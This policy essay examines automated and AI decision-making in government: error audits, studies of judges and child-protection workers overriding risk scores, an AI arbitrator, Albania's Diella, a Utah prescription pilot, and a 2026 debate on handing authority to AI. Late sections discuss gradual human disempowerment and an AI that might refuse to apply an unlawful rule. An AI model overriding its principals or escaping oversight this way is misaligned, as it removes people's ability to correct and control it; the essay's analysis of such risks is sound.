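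### Systems that nobody has studied

Most of these cases are known because something went badly wrong. Dozens of provisions in Australian law authorise automated decisions, and few of the systems behind them have probably faced anything like a royal commission. Some probably make fewer mistakes than the officials they replaced. Others may be making unnoticed mistakes, particularly in people's favour, since someone who is overpaid is unlikely to sue. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of a faulty risk score in Pennsylvania, notes that such technical problems are common but few organisations disclose them. The known cases can show how automated decisions go wrong, but they are very little help in estimating how often.

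Aviation has better evidence, because EUROCONTROL's study of how pilots respond to TCAS used recordings of ordinary flights. A benefits agency could get similar evidence by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again, including cases nobody appealed, without seeing the program's decisions. If 20 out of 400 decisions were wrong, the estimated error rate would be about 5 percent, give or take two percentage points. The agency should count errors that favor claimants as well as errors that harm them, and run the same check on decisions made by officials, because their error rate might be higher. Michigan's review of its fraud findings came closest to this, but it was not blind.

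Records of what reviewers do would help as well. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on testing AI in public services, notes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, and it recommends testing the decisions reviewers make. An agency could publish how many results its staff saw, how many they changed and in which direction. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, measures whether a different score would have led to a different decision about the same applicant. The same measure could identify government tools that are officially advisory but determine the decision in practice.

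### What people do with the power to override

Lawmakers often respond to fears about automated decisions by requiring a human to oversee them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, and others leave the final decision to a person. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, which generally means the person can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs other information.

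Green compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They often accept bad advice and reject good advice, and explaining the algorithm to them can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. London police using live facial recognition thought its matches were correct about three times as often as they were.

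Green also argues that oversight rules can let an agency defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the human who checks it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. Green thinks that if officials expect staff to overrule a tool regularly, they should improve it or stop using it. This is a strong objection to using oversight as a substitute for testing, but a weaker one to overseeing a well-tested tool, because even a good formula will sometimes miss a fact that matters.

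The Pennsylvania study is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a program gave most reports a score from 1 to 20. It flagged the cases it rated as especially high-risk as mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop them. A software fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues used data on 11,802 reports to compare the scores workers saw with the scores the program should have shown. Workers investigated 66 percent of all cases flagged as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those flagged by mistake.

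Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the other families in that range.

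The workers still investigated most of the families flagged by mistake. A "mistake" here means that the score differed from the one the program was intended to produce, which could itself be wrong. The workers also had the advantages of being able to look up the correct records behind the score and having learned to do the job without it.

### Bail judges and risk scores

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges already received the risk ratings, so the recommendation gave them no new prediction. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 142,000 cases to compare these defendants with high-risk ones before and after the change. The recommendation raised the share who did not have to post money by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points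 for Black defendants.

Most of the gap came from differences between judges. Those who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation, so a uniform policy produced a racial gap even though individual judges may have treated their own defendants alike. These figures may still change. A later abstract by Albright puts the overall effect for cases near the cut-off at 30 to 40 percent, rather than the earlier 50 percent, and does not mention race.

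Judges required money bail less often, but this freed far fewer people than the policy might have. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the tool.

McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, gives Albright's explanation for why a recommendation can change decisions without adding information. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can prove that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature. In Kentucky, this protection made judges more lenient, but McKay notes that new recommendations in another setting increased immigration detention.

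*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether judges' overrides improved on an algorithm's recommendations. It compared each judge in a large mid-Atlantic city with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, choosing those with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, but cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate it from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

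Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent made overrides no better than chance. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

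Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that the study covered only 62 judges. Their review of research on courts found that risk scores have had modest effects at most, with no sign that judges rely on them too much. In one study, the scores' influence faded over time. The London police did trust an algorithm too much, so it is risky to assume that people generally trust algorithms either too much or too little. Most of the good studies of judges come from the United States and cover only a few tools.

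### What the newer trials found

Randomised evidence is less favourable to the algorithms. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score, in about half of 1,891 bail cases, chosen at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the score automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

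This does not necessarily contradict the study of 62 judges, which held the number of releases constant and tested only how well judges and the algorithm could tell risky defendants from safe ones. The Wisconsin trial also counted the harm from overly strict recommendations. A score can rank people well and still lead to bad decisions if officials set the cut-off in the wrong place.

In Utah, the same assessment was more lenient than the judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from a trial in which judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. For judges who did not see the score, 52.7 percent of all cases were ones in which the assessment recommended release but the judge set cash bail. For judges who saw it, the figure was 46.1 percent, so they still rejected about seven in ten of its recommendations to release. Whether the score improved their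 decisions depends on how much one values avoiding a new crime compared with sparing a harmless person from bail. The assessment uses the same scores everywhere, but each jurisdiction decides how to turn them into recommendations.

The strongest evidence that people and algorithms can work well together comes from another child protection agency. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial with 4,681 reported families and about 170 workers, who met in teams of around five to choose which families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could see an algorithm's score from 1 to 20. Children in those families had 21 percent fewer later hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups.

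The teams did not simply follow the scores, and they did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that with the tool they did not have to search through family history and could concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm would have done worse alone, but legal and practical obstacles kept them from testing this directly. The result for injuries is therefore better supported than the comparison with full automation.

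### When an override is worth having

Information that the person has and the program lacks probably explains much of the difference between these results. The child protection workers had the caller's account, the family's records and, in the trial with teams, one another's opinions. A Utah judge had a short police statement and a list of charges. A pilot usually has less information about the other aircraft than TCAS has, so a strong duty to obey TCAS makes sense.

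An Australian aged care assessor has dealt with the applicant, and so is much more like the child protection workers than the bail judges. The case for letting assessors override the program is therefore stronger than the bail studies alone suggest. But assessors have different incentives from judges. An assessor who raises someone's budget pleases the applicant and does not bear the cost, so assessors would probably set budgets too high more often than too low. If the government restores the override, it should record the reason for each change and have other clinicians re-examine a random sample.

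The gap between the best and worst judges suggests that the department should also use those records to compare individual assessors. An average over all assessors could hide a few whose changes are consistently right and others whose changes are little better than guesses. The department could ask the first group to train their colleagues and require a second opinion on changes made by the rest, instead of letting all assessors make changes on the same terms or letting none of them do so.

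## Giving binding decisions to more capable AI

Most of the programs described so far apply fixed rules. A general-purpose AI model can read a contract or a medical history and write a reasoned answer, so it could take on decisions that nobody has reduced to such rules. Governments and companies have begun to try this, but the best-known experiments give the AI less authority than their names suggest.

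### An arbitrator, a minister and a prescriber

In arbitration, two sides agree to accept a private decision-maker's ruling instead of going to court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs such cases, launched an "AI arbitrator" on November 3, 2025. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it handles two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses, and both parties must agree to use it. The AAA trained it on arbitrators' past rulings in construction cases.

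Suppose a roofer claims $40,000 for extra work, and the building's owner replies that the original price covered it. Both submit their documents to the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, which summarises each side's case for the parties to check. It then weighs the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes whatever seems wrong and issues the final award. The AI's role is advisory because only the final award binds the parties, according to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*.

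How advisory the draft is in practice depends on how often arbitrators depart from it. The parties cannot tell, because the AAA does not show them the draft. In early testing, cases finished 20 to 25 percent faster and cost at least 35 percent less. Some of that saving presumably comes from arbitrators doing less of the analysis, which could also make them less likely to notice a mistake. The human check matters a great deal because American courts can overturn an arbitration award only on narrow grounds such as fraud or bias, not for an ordinary factual error. The AAA could publish how many drafts its arbitrators change, and by how much.

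In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. Diella had previously been an assistant on the government's services website. Rama promised that it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism (Tirana Times, 2025).

Diella has never legally been a minister. The decree that appointed the cabinet did not list it and made Rama responsible for its "establishment and functioning", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. DW found no evidence that the system had a real part in decisions. In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania, a Roadmap for Balanced Innovation* (May 2026), Brojka described the announcement as political communication and expected the state to buy a different system for procurement.

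On November 17, 2026, the government presented a new model for central purchasing. The public broadcaster's headline credited the presentation to "Minister Diella" (Kalemi (2026), in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). But *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë*, the official summary from the Media and Information Agency, states that humans will still make the decisions. Rama said that work on the new electronic system was ready to begin and that Diella was still being prepared for its role. There is no sign that Diella has decided any tenders. The economy minister's target for using AI in procurement is autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

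A less publicised Albanian law may matter more. Brojka notes that amendments passed in 2024 let AI help draft tender documents, run digital auctions and monitor contracts. AI can also automatically freeze a tender when someone complains, and unfreeze it depending on the response. An automatic freeze would bind officials temporarily, much as a trading halt binds brokers. Unfreezing a tender by mistake could do more damage, because the state might sign the contract before anyone had properly considered the complaint. The amendments do not specify which institution would be liable.

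Utah has come closest to giving an AI binding authority. On January 6, 2026, the state and the company Doctronic began a 12-month pilot in which an AI renews routine prescriptions. The AI can renew only drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, according to a letter from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026).

The pilot's authority comes from a temporary waiver. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how existing rules apply to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period if the agency that regulates the field agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. State and federal laws do not technically let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled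 that it did not plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA's decision not to intervene, which the agency could reverse without any new law.

The licensing board wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and in April it urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed physician reviews every refill. During that phase the AI only makes recommendations. If a later phase drops the review, renewals will take effect without a doctor seeing them, although a pharmacist could still question one. A refusal by the AI would be less final, since the patient could go to a doctor instead.

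Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time (Deseret News, 2026). That figure measures agreement with doctors rather than harm to patients. A 1 percent disagreement rate would mean 100 disagreements in 10,000 renewals. These might all be trivial, or a few might involve patients whose kidneys can no longer cope with the drug. The physicians' reviews should help show how serious the disagreements are if the state publishes how many renewals physicians rejected and why.

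In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considered, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), whether to require access to patients' existing health records. Without them, the AI may not learn of a test result that the patient has forgotten, though the memorandum also compares the pilot with routine practice, in which American clinicians renew prescriptions on limited information. By October, three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, had pilots in Utah (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

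| System | What the AI produces | Who can stop it first | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arbitrator | Draft award | Human arbitrator | No |
| Diella | No known decisions | Procurement officials | No |
| Utah pilot, first phase | Proposed renewal | Reviewing physician | No |
| Utah pilot, if prior review ends | Renewal | Pharmacist | Largely |

No general-purpose model seems to have formal final authority yet over what a person owes or is entitled to. Driverless cars already act without anyone approving each turn, but they do not make decisions of that kind. Australia might not need a new law to give a model this authority. Under the country's broadly worded deeming provisions, a department might be able to replace a formula with a general-purpose model, and the model's output would immediately count as an official's decision.

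### What binding authority could add

One attraction of using a single model is that it could apply the same standard to every roofing contract dispute, while two arbitrators may read the same contract differently. However, a general model's answer can change with the wording of the question, so a claimant with a well-written statement might do better than another with the same facts and a clumsy statement. An agency can test for this by rewriting the same case in 50 ways and counting how often the result changes.

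Speed matters most when people are waiting for something they need, like a patient who has run out of blood pressure tablets or the older Australians who were waiting weeks for an aged care assessment. Speed matters much less when the decision takes something away, because a debt notice that arrives three months sooner mainly helps the agency. This suggests letting an AI approve benefits on its own but only recommend refusals and penalties. The same division works less well in medicine, where a wrong approval can injure the patient.

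The argument from bribery depends most directly on the AI's output being binding. Suppose an AI ranks five bids to build a road, and an official has taken money from the firm in third place. If the ranking is advisory, the official can pick that firm anyway and invent a reason. If the ranking is binding, the firm has to corrupt an earlier step, for instance by getting someone to write a specification that only its machines can meet.

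Giving an AI binding authority over tenders could also corrupt the people who maintain the system. The agency that created Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders, according to a 24 Orë headline that credits the story to OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. Brojka adds that a system trained on past tenders may learn to favour firms that won them corruptly, and would then make the results look legitimate. A less drastic option is to let officials depart from the ranking but publish each departure with the official's name and reasons. Officials could then still correct a bad ranking, and there would be evidence if they abused that power.

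Finally, a human veto can make decisions less accurate. Suppose an AI gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of these errors but also overturns 3 percent of the 980 correct results, or about 29. The number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to 39. If the AI had got 200 cases wrong, the same reviewer would have corrected 100 and added 24, reducing the total to 124. The more accurate the AI is, the more careful a reviewer has to be to improve on it. In the first case, the reviewer would have to overturn less than about 1 percent of the correct results to reduce the number of errors.

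The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are. A physician who stops one dangerous renewal and delays ten harmless ones may have done well. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer looks at every case. On appeal, a reviewer sees only disputed cases, where errors are probably more common, so there are fewer correct results to overturn by mistake. But many people with a good case never appeal. A veto is also more useful when the reviewer has information the program lacks, as the child protection workers did.

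### What people could lose

Today's arbitrators learned their work by hearing cases and writing awards. If their successors mostly revise an AI's drafts, they will have less experience to judge those drafts by. The hotline workers in Pennsylvania who spotted faulty risk scores had learned to do the job without the scores. An agency could preserve such skills by having staff decide some cases from scratch, as airlines make pilots practise in simulators, but it would have to pay for this even when everything seems to be going well.

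Overrides could fall because the AI had improved or because its reviewers had stopped thinking critically about its drafts. An agency could find out which by adding some deliberately wrong drafts to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux raises the same problem for society as a whole when he asks how people would know that they were losing their agency by leaving decisions to machines.

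People could also lose the standing to object, meaning that others would no longer have much reason to listen. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI takes over more of the work, that dependence weakens, and people's wishes may count for less even if they keep every formal right. No AI has to seize power for this to happen. Each step can look sensible to the organisation that takes it, especially if its competitors have already done the same.

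The Michigan case illustrates the theory on a small scale, because without staff the agency would have had nobody to resist harsh fraud findings or warn the director about them. But cases like these can hardly test a theory about whole societies over many years. The people who got Robodebt and MiDAS reversed could still turn to courts, journalists and elected politicians, and those institutions still depended on people.

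Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect slower change that people can control. They argue that organisations adopt new technology only as fast as they can change their habits and rules, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They also think engineers can keep a system under control without a person approving each output, by restricting what it can access, monitoring it, and adding fail-safes and circuit breakers. The American stock exchanges' use of pilot periods supports this view fairly well, but the welfare agencies are counterexamples because they automated high-stakes decisions quickly and with little testing.

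Replacing many officials with one model can also concentrate errors on the same kind of person, even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose 100 officials each get 2 percent of their cases wrong for different reasons. Someone who is wrongly refused in one office might succeed in another. If a single model also gets 2 percent of cases wrong, its mistakes may consistently affect the same group, such as people with two part-time jobs, who would then be refused wherever they applied. They would probably lose on appeal too if the appeal body used the same model or one trained in a similar way.

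One advantage of a concentrated error is that once someone notices the pattern, an agency can search for everyone who fits it, as the exchanges did after the halts of August 2015. The search requires records of what the system received and decided. If the same AI also keeps those records, sorts the complaints and picks out the affected cases, the agency depends on that AI to reverse the AI's own decisions. Tennessee's Medicaid agency had a similar difficulty with much simpler software when it could not identify the families whose files it had merged.

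Blockchains handle this better in one respect, because the shared ledger showed what each investor in The DAO had lost. An agency could store its case files and decisions with a separate body, such as an auditor or court, in a form people can search without the AI. Someone must also have the power to switch the system off. If a small group holds that power, it needs limits too, as the debate over Arbitrum's emergency council shows.

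### Which lessons still apply to general models

Judges could examine the older systems directly, as they did with Idaho's formula and Michigan's if-then rules. A general model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that its developer adjusted during training, and a judge would learn very little from reading them about why one claim failed. A judge could instead order an experiment in which experts run the same file many times, changing only the claimant's diagnosis or pattern of earnings. A general model may be easier to test this way than a human official, who would soon realise what was going on.

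The experiment works only if the model that made the decision still exists. Suppose someone loses a claim in March and appeals in September, after the developer has released a new version. If the new version grants the claim, the first decision may have been wrong, or the standard may have changed. Agencies would have to keep each version running, with the exact instructions and documents it received. Commercial developers retire old models, so an agency's contract should guarantee access until the last possible appeal, which may be years after the decision.

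A general model would probably explain decisions better than Michigan's vague questionnaires or Tennessee's 95 pages of rules did. It could tell each person, in plain words and in their own language, which fact decided the case. But it can also write a fluent explanation of a wrong decision. In the EU, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires an explanation to describe what actually produced the result, and the model's explanation may not do so. A convincing letter could persuade someone with a good case to give up. It could also persuade reviewers, so they should reach their own view before they read the AI's reasons.

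German law generally allows full automation only where an official would have no discretion. This rule was easy to defend when programs could not weigh the circumstances of a case, but a general model can produce a plausible judgement about whether a particular wheelchair is a reasonable expense for a particular person. The better reason for the rule may now be that a minister or official has to answer for choices the law leaves open, and nobody can question a model in parliament or vote it out.

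The most hopeful difference is that a capable model might notice when a rule is unlawful or misfires. Robodebt's program could only calculate averages. A general model with the same instructions and a copy of the Social Security Act might have pointed out that the Act required debts to be based on what people earned in each fortnight. It might also have noticed that a student had earned all their wages in the summer.

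But government lawyers gave much the same warning before Robodebt began, and it did not stop the scheme. A warning from an AI would be just as easy to ignore if it went only to the department that wanted the savings. If the AI could instead refuse to apply the rule, it would have some authority over the government, and if it misread the law, the mistake would affect every case at once.

An AI could be given the narrower power to pause a case and refer it to a tribunal or another body outside the department, much as exchange staff can add a trading pause. Pausing a debt notice does little harm, since the person keeps their money in the meantime. But pausing a benefit payment could leave someone without food, so an AI that doubts a payment should let it continue while a person looks into it.

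### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should hand over to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, pass authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. Supporters often start from self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less when statistics show that the cars drive more safely. By the same reasoning, they argue, refusing to let a better system prevent disasters or cure diseases would be irrational or even unethical.

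Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" were ones "we really want to turn" over to AI. He also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

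The critics put self-determination first. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said people should have agency over the future. At a conference that month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it.

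Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and argued that AI must stay subject to legitimate democratic processes. He wrote that even if an autocrat could decide faster, that would not justify giving up self-government. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. For tasks, he thought more automation was clearly desirable in many cases, but he saw reasons to slow or stop some uses, such as AI helping to build its successors without enough supervision.

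Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its reporting.

The two sides' stated positions are closer than their tone suggests. Both reject government by AI, and both sell products that do more and more work without human involvement. Amodei's distinction is clear for a cancer drug and for a parliament, but many public decisions fall on both sides of it. Calculating one person's welfare debt is a clerical task, but a program that does this for hundreds of thousands of people also determines how the state treats them. Robodebt did so under a rule that Parliament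 had never approved.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further on November 30 and called on all countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He was most worried about AI that could improve itself with little or no human involvement. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Burnham hopes to turn these guardrails into an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

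For permanent control, the first guardrail requires that people be able to notice a problem and intervene. A system could meet that standard while making binding decisions in individual cases. This is more practical than requiring a person to approve every output, which would rule out automatic trading halts and be hard to reconcile with pilots' duty to obey a collision warning. However, although Australian ministers could have switched off Robodebt at any time, the people who received debt notices needed someone outside the government who could stop the whole scheme.
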